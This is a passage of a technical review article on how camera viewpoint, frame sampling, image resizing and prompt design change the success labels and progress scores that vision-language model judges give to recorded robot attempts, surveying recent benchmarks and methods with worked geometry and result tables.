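# How Camera View, Frame Sampling and Rendering Change Vision-Language Model Judgments of Robots

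## What is a vision-language model given when it judges a robot?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text or scores. Robotics researchers now use VLMs as judges. They give the model a recording of a robot and the instruction for its task, and treat the output as a verdict on the attempt. A VLM judge can be a general-purpose model prompted without further training, or one that researchers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on robot recordings with known outcomes.

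Researchers use vision-language models to judge robots because one experiment can produce thousands of attempts, and people are slow and expensive reviewers. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four uses for the verdicts: rewarding a learning robot, filtering training data, ranking control programs, and triggering retries. It also tested thirteen models on 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen public sources, and the best model got roughly one verdict in four wrong.

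A verdict should depend on what the robot did, but the model receives only images and text, and other people's choices have shaped both.

### From the scene to the verdict

One FailBench recording shows a robot arm whose task is to put an apple in a bowl. About 63 seconds in, the gripper drops the apple, which never reaches the bowl. A single camera outside the robot filmed the episode.

The first choice is the camera's viewpoint (its position, direction and field of view). The laboratory that makes the recording usually chooses it, often without planning for a model to judge the result. For example, six of the real-world sources in FailBench come from projects that were not aimed at detecting failures. Laboratories use fixed cameras, which are separate from the robot, and wrist cameras, which are mounted on the arm and move with it. Whoever assembles a dataset then picks among the available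 views. In *ROBOMETER*, a paper on a fine-tuned judge of the same name, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) mostly kept views from fixed cameras. They made an exception for DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings with wide-angle wrist cameras. They dropped the wrist views from another dataset, MolmoACT, because those views were narrow and often left out the object in the robot's grip.

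The judge's input also depends on frame sampling, which is the choice of how many frames it receives and how far apart they are. Sometimes the person running the evaluation makes this choice, and sometimes the company that serves the model does. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on video editing, used both approaches. Its evaluators gave Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, two frames per second and GPT-5 one per second, but they uploaded whole videos to Gemini and left the sampling to Google's processing. Navasardyan and colleagues gave the full clip to models that accept video and 32 evenly spaced stills to the rest. For two of their fourteen sources, the original publishers had released only a start frame and an end frame, so no other sampling was possible. In the apple episode, the judge may not see the accident at all if the frames are too far apart. An object falling 20 centimeters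 takes about 0.2 seconds, so one frame per second would miss the fall about four times in five, though the empty bowl stays in view until the recording ends.

The images are then resized, partly by the dataset's makers and partly by default settings in the model's software. Liang and colleagues shrank every image until its shorter side was 240 pixels, to save storage. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in video models, describes how Qwen models then round each side to a multiple of a fixed number of pixels. If that number is 32, a frame of 640 by 360 pixels becomes 640 by 352. The settings for frames and pixels can also interact. For Qwen3-VL, *MEDit-Bench* capped the total number of pixels in a video, which lets the software trade the number of frames against the size of each one.

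The model's developers determined the next step, in which a vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, cuts each frame into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In Qwen3-VL, a small network then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one token, the unit that the language model works on (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical robot image of 256 by 256 pixels. With patches 16 pixels wide, the frame has 256 patches and becomes an 8-by-8 grid of 64 tokens, each covering 1,024 pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues estimate that in a shot of the whole workspace, the evidence of success in a fine task, such as a peg sitting fully in its hole, may occupy a few dozen pixels, or a few percent of one token's area. Such a detail can survive because the encoder shares information between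 patches, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Qwen3-VL's video software also compresses time. It puts one or two frames in each pack and writes a time in seconds as text before the pack. For a pair, it writes the average of the two frames' times (*Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, 2026). A frame showing an open gripper and one showing it closed can therefore share a single time label. Robometer instead encodes every frame separately.

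The prompt contains the robot's instruction, some definition of success and the format of the answer. It is the part of the input that users of a general-purpose model control most directly, though a fine-tuned judge usually comes with its developers' own prompt. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level rubric that considers only the final state, from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Its prompts define "left" and "right" from the perspective of the robot's base, or from that of the camera if the base is out of view. The meaning of "put the cup to the left of the plate" can therefore reverse when someone moves the camera across the table and the base drops out of the picture.

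Finally, the model produces an output, which can be a word, a grade, a paragraph of reasoning, or a number from a small network that the developers have attached to the model. For the apple episode, Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-it gave the verdict "success".

### Three kinds of output, and how each becomes a reward

In robot learning a reward is the number that training tries to maximize. A judge can supply it in several ways.

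A success label is a yes-or-no verdict on whether an attempt achieved the instructed task. For the dropped apple, the correct label is "no". The label can be used directly as a reward, with 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. But as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a signal at the end does not distinguish a robot that is advancing from one that is standing still or undoing its earlier work.

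A preference label is a verdict on which of two images or attempts better achieves the task. If the apple lies against the bowl in attempt A and has not moved in attempt B, the label is "A". One comparison is not yet a reward. Researchers collect many of them and fit a scoring function R, commonly under the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Fitting the reward function R raises its value for the winner of each comparison and lowers it for the loser, and the robot then trains on R. The 2024 method RL-VLM-F builds its reward from image pairs this way. A wrong label harms training indirectly, by distorting R, which later scores every state.

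A progress score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how much of the task is done at a given frame. A judge might give 0.5 when the gripper has carried the apple halfway to the bowl, and perhaps 0.1 after the apple falls. Researchers can use the score itself as the reward at every step, use its increase since the previous step, or grade the whole attempt once at the end, as Lee and colleagues do with their five levels. The choice affects how much a camera can distort learning. If a viewpoint adds 0.1 to every score, the increases between steps stay the same, but a rule that declares success above 0.9 will do so too early.

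Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to predict either success or progress, then used its outputs as rewards to train robots on three simulated manipulation tasks. Progress rewards, whether continuous or in five steps, worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned success label did clearly worse.

### Robometer, a fine-tuned progress judge

Liang and colleagues built Robometer on Qwen3-VL-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body. Their main change to the model was to add a learned "progress token" after the tokens of each frame and compute the scores from it. A mask lets this token draw only on the instruction, the current frame and earlier frames, so a score cannot depend on what happens later, and the judge can run while the robot is still moving.

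A small network, or head, reads each progress token and spreads probability over ten bins between 0 and 1. The score is the average of the bin centers, weighted by probability. Tu and colleagues, who adapt Robometer in their own work, write it as

ŷ = Σ c_b p_b, with c_b = (b + ½)/10 for b = 0, …, 9.

If the head puts probability 0.5 on the bin centered at 0.65, 0.3 on 0.75 and 0.2 on 0.55, the score is 0.66. The score can only range from 0.05 to 0.95, because those are the outermost bin centers. A separate success head reads the same position in the sequence and estimates whether the task is complete at that frame. In experiments on a physical robot, Liang and colleagues used the progress scores as rewards and the success head to decide when to end an attempt.

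Robometer can also take two recordings at once. A preference token at the end of the sequence combines information from both, and a third head turns it into a preference label. The prompt always includes instructions both to pick the better of two attempts and to give a progress value for every frame of the first one, with 0 if the robot is doing some other task.

Liang and colleagues set the training target at frame t of T in a successful demonstration to t/T, after correcting for idle time at the end. This is an imperfect measure of progress because it tracks elapsed time, so it rises even if the robot pauses for five seconds partway through. Failed attempts have no such scale, so most of them are used in training only through comparisons. Tu and colleagues worked in simulation, where they could compute progress more directly from the physical state of the objects.

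### What the label should not depend on

Let s be the physical state history of an attempt, meaning everything the robot and the objects did, and let v be the way someone shows it: the camera, the frames, the resolution, and whether the picture is real footage or a render, an image computed by a simulator. The judge is a function f. The ideal is invariance: for any two presentations v and v′,

f(s, v) = f(s, v′).

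The apple is either in the bowl or on the floor, and moving the camera does not change which.

A judge cannot strictly meet this requirement, because it has access only to the images o = g(s, v), not to s. Suppose that two histories, one a success and the other a failure, produce the same images from a certain camera. Any function of the images must return the same output for both, so a yes-or-no label is wrong for one of them, however the judge is trained. Tu and colleagues describe nearly such a case, in which a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind it can look alike from some angles. The right output is the probability of success given the images. If the images contain no information about the outcome and six in ten such attempts succeed, that probability is 0.6.

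Two views should therefore get the same label if both show the decisive evidence. When a view hides that evidence, the model should become less certain rather than switch to a confident opposite verdict. Many set-ups don't let the model express uncertainty. FailBench, for example, accepts only success or failure. Lee and colleagues were stricter when they checked their training labels, telling the checking model to reject any recording in which the key details were not visible. Robometer's ten bins can represent doubt, but averaging them hides it. Half the probability at 0.15 and half at 0.95 gives 0.55, the same score as for a robot that is plainly halfway through the task.

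A wrong label can thus have two causes. The first is lost evidence, where the images that reach the model do not show the fact needed to choose the right label. The arm may block the camera, the slip may fall between two frames, or shrinking the picture may have closed the gap between peg and hole. The second is misreading, where the model misinterprets evidence that the images do contain. Evidence should count as lost only if it is missing from the model's input after sampling and resizing. Anything the encoder discards later counts as misreading, since a better model could have kept it. One way to check for lost evidence is to show a careful person exactly the frames that the model received. If the person can tell what happened, the evidence was not lost.

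The apple episode is a misreading by this test, because the bowl is empty in every frame after the fall, yet the reasoning text from Gemma-4-31B-it describes the apple as clearly visible inside it. Lee and colleagues show similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 for a drawer that stayed shut and 2 out of 5 for one the robot had pulled open. It also gave full marks for a toy monkey that the gripper was still holding above the towel it was supposed to be placed on.

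Another FailBench recording contains both faults. The robot has to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closes. In the first camera view, the grapes appear to sit between the gripper's jaws, so that view alone would hide the failure. The model, again Gemma-4-31B-it, also received two other views that plainly show the grapes still on the table, yet it output "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the model's reasoning texts and got the impression that it tended to output "success" when its reasoning was uncertain. They read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so they did not measure this tendency.

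Some evidence is invisible to every camera. Liang and colleagues note that their judge cannot detect contact forces or the firmness of a grip until the consequences become visible. Other missing evidence calls for another camera, other frames or more pixels, while misreading the evidence calls for a better model or prompt. Tu and colleagues give their judge the exact position of each camera, which helps it interpret a view but cannot restore what an obstacle hides.

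### Measuring the judge

Researchers score these judges in several ways, and the measures do not all require the same knowledge.

| Measure | Definition | Perfect value | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly | 1 (guessing gives 0.5) | True outcome |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average distance between predicted and true progress score | 0 | True progress |
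| Value-order correlation (VOC) | Correlation between progress scores and the time order of the frames in a successful recording | 1 | That the attempt succeeded |
| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order minus pairs in the wrong order, divided by all pairs | 1 (full reversal gives -1) | True ordering |
| Flip rate | Share of recordings whose label changes when only the presentation changes | 0, if every view shows the evidence | None |
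| Cross-view spread | Standard deviation of the scores given to one physical state seen from different cameras | 0, under the same condition | None |

Balanced accuracy prevents a judge from scoring well just by favoring the more common answer. RoboFAC-7B, a model fine-tuned to analyze robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It labeled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

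Mean absolute error depends on the grading scale. Lee and colleagues report 0.665 for their best model on grades from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Value-order correlation is the easiest measure to score well on for the wrong reason, because a judge that merely counted frames would score a perfect 1. Kendall's tau is harder to score well on when researchers use it to rank whole attempts. If a judge ranks a failure, a partial success and a full success but swaps the first two, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, so tau is 1/3. Liang and colleagues trained one version of Robometer on progress alone and another with comparisons and failed attempts added. In unfamiliar scenes, the correlation was nearly the same for both versions (0.93 and 0.94), but tau rose from 0.31 to 0.64 with the additions. Tu and colleagues instead apply tau to moments within one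 recording, so their values are not comparable with Robometer's.

All four measures compare the judge's answers with the truth, while flip rate and cross-view spread compare the judge's own answers with each other. Accuracy is a poor substitute for those two. In an invented example, cameras A and B both film the same 100 attempts, 50 successes and 50 failures.

| | Right from camera B | Wrong from camera B | Total |
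|---|---|---|---|
| Right from camera A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong from camera A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% from either camera, yet 20 labels flip between them. If every cell is half successes and half failures, balanced accuracy is also 0.80 from both cameras. In that case, someone who uses the judge to select successful attempts for training would keep 50 recordings with either camera, but only 40 would be the same. With 20 errors per camera, the number of flips could range from 0, if the errors fall on the same recordings, to 40, if they never coincide.

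A flip also reveals an error even when the true outcome is unknown, because two opposite labels for one attempt cannot both be right. But a judge that never flips can still be wrong, so flip rate is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy. A judge that answered "failure" to everything would have a flip rate of zero, and RoboFAC-7B came close to that on its 60 recordings.

Comparing two ways of presenting a recording to the same model also requires a baseline, because many models choose their words partly at random and can label the same images differently on two runs. Navasardyan and colleagues used the most deterministic settings available for all such comparisons. If a model has no deterministic setting, the experimenter can submit identical images twice, count how often the labels change, and subtract that from the changes seen between the two presentations.

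## Does the same attempt get a different score from another camera?

It often does, and part of the reason is geometry. Two cameras that film one attempt record different evidence of it. The pinhole model, which treats a camera as a single point that all light passes through, shows how. If a point lies a distance X to the side of the line along which the camera looks, and a distance Z away along that line, it appears

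u = fX/Z

pixels from the center of the image. Here f is the focal length in pixels, which grows as the field of view narrows. Take f = 300, which gives an image 256 pixels wide a field of view of about 46 degrees, and put a gripper 1 meter away.

When the gripper moves 5 centimeters sideways, its image shifts by 300 × 0.05 / 1 = 15 pixels. When it moves 5 centimeters toward the camera instead, a point on the gripper 10 centimeters off the axis moves from 30 to 300 × 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 31.6 pixels from the image center, a shift of only 1.6 pixels. A point on the axis does not shift, and the gripper just looks about 5% larger. If each token covers a square 32 pixels wide, as in the example in the previous section, the sideways move spans about half a token and the move toward the camera spans about a twentieth.

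For small moves, the approach produces X/Z times the shift of an equal sideways move. Motion in depth therefore produces the smallest shift near the middle of the picture, where people usually put the task. A camera at right angles to the first would show the approach as sideways motion and the sideways move as motion in depth. A camera 30 degrees further around the table would show the same approach as a shift of about 7.5 pixels.

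Projection can also make a failure resemble a success. In an example from Tu and colleagues, a cube that stands behind another looks stacked on it. Suppose the cubes are 4 centimeters wide and the camera is 1 meter away, looking down at 30 degrees. The upper cube of a real stack appears about 10 pixels above the lower one, and so does a cube that stands on the table 7 centimeters further back. The only clues are that the cube at the back looks about one pixel smaller and that the top face of the front cube stays visible, as a strip about 6 pixels high that a stacked cube would cover. From the side, the same two cubes appear about 20 pixels apart and are easy to tell from a stack.

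Occlusion, where one object blocks the view of another, is worse than a faint clue because the image contains no evidence to interpret. In one of the stacking recordings by Tu and colleagues, the robot's arm hides the stack from one camera while another camera shows it clearly.

### From the front camera to the back camera

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how much worse a judge performs with a new camera. Their robot arm had six tasks, which were to insert a small, medium or large gear into a basket or to remove it. Human operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations, and people marked the frames in which each task was complete. The team then fine-tuned a single three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, an early VLM from DeepMind, to judge all six tasks.

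For comparison, the laboratory's robotics team had built a separate image classifier for each task, a much smaller network that labeled single frames. Both kinds of judge were trained only on footage from the basket's front camera, and Du and colleagues then tested them on recordings from a camera at the back. An attempt counted as a success if the judge labeled its beginning unfinished and its end finished.

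| Task | Flamingo, front | Flamingo, back | Bespoke, front | Bespoke, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 96.0% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| Insert medium gear | 94.4% | 89.8% | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Insert large gear | 95.0% | 89.7% | 99.1% | 50.9% |
| Remove small gear | 82.1% | 76.7% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Remove medium gear | 83.4% | 75.9% | 98.7% | 53.8% |
| Remove large gear | 87.2% | 79.4% | 98.4% | 72.8% |

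Moving the camera lowered Flamingo's balanced accuracy by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points and that of the bespoke classifiers by 11.5 to 48.3 points. On three tasks, the classifiers ended close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. Clutter hurt Flamingo less than moving the camera did. Adding extra pegs and a board to the basket, while keeping the front camera, lowered its balanced accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

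Du and colleagues suggest that Flamingo held up because its earlier training covered a wide variety of images and text. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training, because Flamingo also received short clips instead of single frames and learned all six tasks together. The front-camera scores are inflated for both judges, because that test set contained all the training recordings plus only 2,076 new ones. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from unfamiliar recordings rather than the camera angle.

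We also can't tell from the averages how many verdicts changed. For removing the large gear, Flamingo's error rate was 12.8% from the front and 20.6% from the back. If both cameras had filmed the same attempts, half of them successes, anywhere from 7.8% to 33.4% of the labels could have differed between the two views.

### Is a wrist camera better than a camera outside the robot?

In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) instead asked which of three viewpoints gives the most accurate progress scores. They needed recordings of poor attempts with known progress, so they made them in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. They took demonstrations by human operators, inserted random movements at chosen moments, and then either ended the attempt or steered the robot back to the demonstrated path. This produced 543 videos of 27 tasks, from turning a tap to restocking a pantry, with outcomes from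 complete failure to near-expert success.

The simulator supplied the true progress. For each part of a task, Schroeder and colleagues computed a distance d that combined how far the gripper was from the object, how far the object was from its goal, and how far the scene was from the next key moment of the demonstration. They converted it to progress with

v = (d_max − d) / (d_max − d_min),

so that progress is 0 at the largest distance in that part of the attempt and 1 at the smallest.

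Schroeder and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a VLM, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three worked best with the wrist camera. With fixed cameras to the left and right of the robot, the model's estimates correlated less with true progress, and it described a larger share of frames falsely. They think the likely cause is that the outside cameras sometimes lost sight of the object or gripper. Distance could also explain the decline, because the outside cameras stood far enough back to show the whole arm, and an object at twice the distance is half as wide in the image. Their experiment does not separate the effect of distance from that of losing sight of the object or gripper.

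The ranking was reversed on a real two-armed robot. In *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities*, Zoppellari, Becattini and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, not a VLM, to predict progress, using about 300 demonstrations from Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with one camera on its head and one on each arm. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean absolute error was 6.2 points with the head camera alone, compared with 9.4 and 10.0 for the arm cameras.

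Those two errors are large, given that a baseline that ignores the picture and outputs the average progress for each frame number had an error of 10.0 on the same test. Zoppellari and colleagues suggest that the arm cameras had only a partial view, or that the objects in the grippers blocked it. The tasks probably contributed too, because they included pushing chairs and taking an elevator, and a close-up of one gripper shows little of either.

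Tu and colleagues found almost no difference between a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They fine-tuned Robometer, the progress judge described in the previous section, on recordings from both cameras of three real tasks with cups. The error was 0.104 from the fixed camera and 0.107 from the wrist camera. These recordings contained no failed attempts, and the "true" progress was elapsed time, so the test would not reveal whether a camera hid a missed grasp.

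The three results are compatible if the best camera is the one that shows the objects that the judgment depends on large and unobstructed. That can be the wrist camera in a kitchen pick-and-place task, but is more likely to be the head camera when the robot drives across a room.

### Judging an image against a demonstration from another angle

Some judges receive a successful demonstration along with the attempt, as a guide to each stage. If the demonstration comes from another camera, the judge has to match the stages across viewpoints. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RoboMind, a collection of recordings of real robots that people operated remotely. The benchmark has 3,325 images from 240 recordings. In the camera part, the model receives key frames from a demonstration, each with its progress value, and one image from some point in the task. It must output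 the progress in that image, or "N/A" if the image does not fit the demonstration.

In the same-view setting, one camera supplied both the demonstration and the image. In the cross-view setting, they came from different cameras. Zhang and colleagues used three measures on images that do have a correct answer:

- Normalized score error measures how far each predicted score is from the true one.
- Progress rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true progress within a recording, averaged over recordings. It depends only on the order of the scores, and 1 is perfect.
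- The false rejection rate is the share of these images to which the model answers "N/A".

| Model | Error, same view | Error, cross view | Rank correlation, same view | Rank correlation, cross view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.4 | 45.7 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.2 | 33.4 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
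| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.6 | 34.1 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| ProgressLM-3B, supervised | 15.5 | 20.4 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| ProgressLM-3B, with reinforcement learning | 10.3 | 15.2 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The errors are percentages, and the number in each model's name, except GPT-5's, is its size in billions of parameters. GPT-5 ordered the stages equally well whether or not the cameras differed, but its scores were less accurate when they did. Most of the other models were worse at both ordering and scoring when the cameras differed.

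Zhang and colleagues' results do not consistently support their statement that small and medium-sized models suffered especially large drops. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 32 and 72 billion parameters lost the most rank correlation, and the one with 3 billion lost the least, mainly because its correlation was already low. The model's generation matters at least as much as its size. At 32 billion parameters, the loss was 0.44 for Qwen2.5 and 0.11 for its successor, Qwen3.

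Much of the damage came from models misreading the images, not from evidence missing from them. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks the model to find the closest step of the demonstration and then decide whether the image comes before or after it. On the same cross-view images, this raised the rank correlation of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 0.29 to 0.70, so the images must have contained enough information for the better ordering. But the prompt barely changed GPT-5's results, and it lowered the cross-view correlation of Intern3.5-VL-38B, another open model, from 0.50 to 0.32.

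Training helped more reliably. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 25,000 worked examples of this two-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on another 20,000 samples. The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks, but they did include pairs from different cameras. Cross-view rank correlation rose from 0.29 before training to 0.89 after. Changing the camera still raised the trained model's error by 4.9 points, nearly as much as GPT-5's, and its false rejections from 0.1% to 11.7%. Intern3.5-VL-38B rejected 51.3% of answerable cross-view images, against 0.5% of same-view ones. Answering "N/A" is better than giving a confident wrong score, but a laboratory that used this model to filter recordings would lose about half of the answerable cross-view ones.

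### When the camera changes during an attempt

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, looked inside a simpler kind of judge. CLIP is an older model that turns a picture into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and a sentence into another. Researchers can use the cosine similarity of the two lists as a reward:

r = (e_text · e_image) / (|e_text| |e_image|).

An image of a pressed button should have an embedding closer to that of the text "press the button" than an image of an untouched button does. Zhou and colleagues took images of five simulated tasks from three viewpoints and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. The images grouped by camera, not by task. Such plots distort distances, but the pattern suggests that, for this encoder, changing the camera altered the embedding more than replacing a door with a drawer.

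Zhou and colleagues then replayed a successful attempt, switching the camera at random every five steps. The reward jumped up and down with the switches, even though the robot made steady progress. They show this as a curve but don't give a number for the size of the jumps.

Switching cameras is so harmful because an error that a camera adds to every score cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, but only if both scores come from the same camera. Some reward designs benefit from this cancellation. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, rewards the change in score since an earlier moment instead of the score itself. If the two scores come from different cameras, the change also includes the difference between the cameras' errors, which is unrelated to the robot. Hardly any laboratory switches cameras every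 five steps, but many pool recordings from different set-ups, and ranking those recordings by score brings in the same difference.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem with only 500 simulated images, which showed the same scenes from several viewpoints. They trained one encoder to describe the scene and another to describe the view. A third network had to rebuild a picture from the scene description of one image and the view description of another. If the scene description still contained information about its original camera, the rebuilt picture would tend to be wrong. Further training terms made descriptions of the same scene from different cameras more similar and kept them aligned with the text.

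The view encoder was discarded after training. The remaining embeddings grouped by task, and the reward stayed steady through the camera switches. This is good evidence that this kind of viewpoint error can be removed, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is in current judges, because CLIP compresses the whole picture into one embedding, whereas models like Qwen3-VL keep a separate token for each region.

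### Seventeen cameras and four tasks

Tu and colleagues ran the most systematic of these tests. They used four tasks from the ManiSkill simulator: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking one cube on another, and inserting a peg from the side. Each task had 600 recorded attempts: 360 successes, 120 failures, and 120 that contained a mistake followed by a recovery. They trained the judge on 420 of these and used 120 for the final test. The simulator can render any state from any position, so the same attempt could be shown from many cameras.

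The training cameras stood up to 90 degrees to either side of a reference direction. The 17 test cameras consisted of one standard camera and four groups of four:

- familiar angles, inside the training range
- edge angles, just outside it
- far angles, further around the robot
- a narrower field of view, between 26 and 32 degrees

The edge and far cameras were 1 to 61 degrees outside the training range. The table gives the mean absolute error when the judge receives a single camera view, first for Robometer as released and then after ordinary fine-tuning on images from the task.

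| Task | Judge | Familiar | Edge | Far | Narrower field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | Released | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| PickCube | Fine-tuned | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| PushCube | Released | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| PushCube | Fine-tuned | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| StackCube | Released | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.302 |
| StackCube | Fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
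| PegInsertionSide | Released | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.168 |
| PegInsertionSide | Fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.052 |

The released judge was about equally inaccurate from every group of cameras. This is a weak form of robustness, because an error of 0.24 is roughly the difference between a task half done and one three-quarters done. Fine-tuning lowered the error everywhere, but on two tasks it also made the judge's accuracy depend on the camera angle. For PushCube, the error was 0.163 at far angles, about twice the 0.074 at familiar ones, and the ratio for PegInsertionSide was nearly the same. PickCube and StackCube showed no such increase. Even for PushCube at far angles, fine-tuning was worthwhile, since the released judge's error there was 0.262.

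The split between tasks fits the geometry described at the start of this section, although Tu and colleagues do not test this. Picking and stacking both involve lifting a cube, which looks much the same from every side of the table. Pushing a cube and inserting a peg sideways depend on horizontal movement, which may run across one camera's picture but straight toward another camera. A judge that has learned how a push looks from the training cameras would then misjudge it from a new direction.

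Scores from different cameras can differ for a single moment even when the group averages are similar. For the fine-tuned PickCube judge, the cross-view spread ranged from 0.041 to 0.057 across groups. If the errors in two cameras' scores are independent and about that large, the scores for one state typically differ by 0.06 to 0.08.

### Supplying the position of the camera

With ordinary fine-tuning, the judge must infer the camera's position from the image. A gripper can look large because it is near or because the field of view is narrow, and the same movement in the image should be interpreted differently in each case. Tu and colleagues therefore gave the judge the camera geometry directly, as Plücker rays. A Plücker ray is six numbers that identify a line in space, here the line of sight through the center of each image token.

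The calculation starts with a token centered at image position (u, v). A matrix K holds the camera's internal properties, such as its focal length. Multiplying the inverse of K by (u, v, 1) gives the direction of the line relative to the camera. A rotation matrix R and a shift t, which together describe the camera's pose, then convert it to the coordinates of the room:

d = Rᵀ K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)ᵀ, scaled to length 1.

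The direction alone is not enough, since two cameras side by side can look in the same direction along different lines. The position of the camera is c = −Rᵀt, and its cross product with the direction,

m = c × d,

is called the moment. Any other point on the line gives the same moment, so m belongs to the line and not to one place on it. Its length is the distance from the line to the origin of the room's coordinates. The ray is the pair r = (d, m).

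Suppose the camera with f = 300 is at (1, 0, 0), looking straight at a spot on the robot 1 meter away, which is the origin. A token 30 pixels to the right of the image center has the direction (−0.995, 0.0995, 0). Its moment is (0, 0, 0.0995), so the line passes about 10 centimeters from the origin. These six numbers would change if someone moved the camera or zoomed in, even if the token looked the same.

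A small network converts each ray into a list of the same length as the visual token x and adds it:

x′ = x + g(r).

At the start of training, g outputs zero, so the judge keeps its original abilities. It then learns how much to use the geometry. A ray alone doesn't determine how far along the line an object is, but it narrows the possibilities. If the cube is resting on the table, for example, the ray can meet the tabletop at only one point.

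Tu and colleagues tested the single-camera version on PickCube. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding the rays lowered the error by 27.0% at familiar angles, 14.8% at edge angles, 13.9% at far angles and 21.2% with the narrower field of view. The cross-view spread also fell to between 0.034 and 0.048. The models with and without the rays received the same images and the same amount of training.

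The improvement was largest at the familiar angles, so the rays seem to improve the judge's accuracy in general more than its ability to handle new camera positions. Ordinary fine-tuning also had no trouble with far angles on PickCube, and the paper gives no single-camera result with rays for PushCube or PegInsertionSide, where it did have trouble. Each comparison rests on a single training run. The team selected a version of each model partly by its error on edge and far cameras, so only the narrower field of view was entirely new at the test. Computing the rays also requires calibrated cameras, which rules out many old recordings. The next section examines another remedy, adding a second camera.

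### Why the 2023 and 2026 results can both hold

Du and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a VLM judge was robust to a new camera, whereas much of the work from 2026 describes such judges as fragile. One difference is what they asked of the judge, because a success label can stay the same when a progress score changes. Suppose successes end at 0.9 and failures at 0.3 from the old camera, and a new camera lowers every score by 0.1. With a success threshold of 0.5, no label changes, but every progress score is off by 0.1. Judging whether a gear is on its peg also leaves a wide margin between success and failure. When the camera changed, GPT-5 similarly kept its ordering while its error grew by 5.9 points. Models that control robots need still more spatial precision. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that one such model, π0.5, succeeded 92.4% of the time after small camera shifts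 and 45.0% of the time after large ones.

The size of the change in angle also matters, but less than one might expect. On PushCube, the error rose steadily from familiar to edge to far angles, but on PickCube it did not rise at all. Du and colleagues do not state the angle between their two cameras, but moving from the front of a basket to the back is not a small change. Both cameras pointed into the basket where the gears were, so the evidence for the verdict probably stayed in view.

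Flamingo had also trained on about 100,000 demonstrations of the tasks it judged. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested had no such training, and the one they did train kept most of its ability to order the stages.

Flamingo is less robust to a change of camera than Du and colleagues' comparison suggests. On the three insertion tasks, its error rate rose from 4.0%, 5.6% and 5.0% with the front camera to 9.0%, 10.2% and 10.3% with the back camera, so someone who used it to sort recordings would have had about twice as many wrong labels after changing the camera. The progress error on PushCube grew by a similar factor at far angles. Flamingo's loss of about 5 points looks small next to the classifiers in that comparison, which collapsed.

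## Does adding a second camera fix the problem?

A second camera can show what the first one misses, and many robots already have one. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Google's announcement of a model for robotics, note that most modern set-ups have several views, such as one from overhead and one from the wrist. How much the extra view improves the label depends mainly on how the judge combines the pictures. There are three common ways:

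- score the recording from each camera separately and average the scores
- put the images from all cameras into one prompt for a general-purpose model
- train a judge on several views at once, so that information from one view can change how it interprets another

Averaging across the two views often helps little. Training a judge on both views together has cut its error by about half or more in simulation, and by less on real robots.

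### What averaging does to a good score

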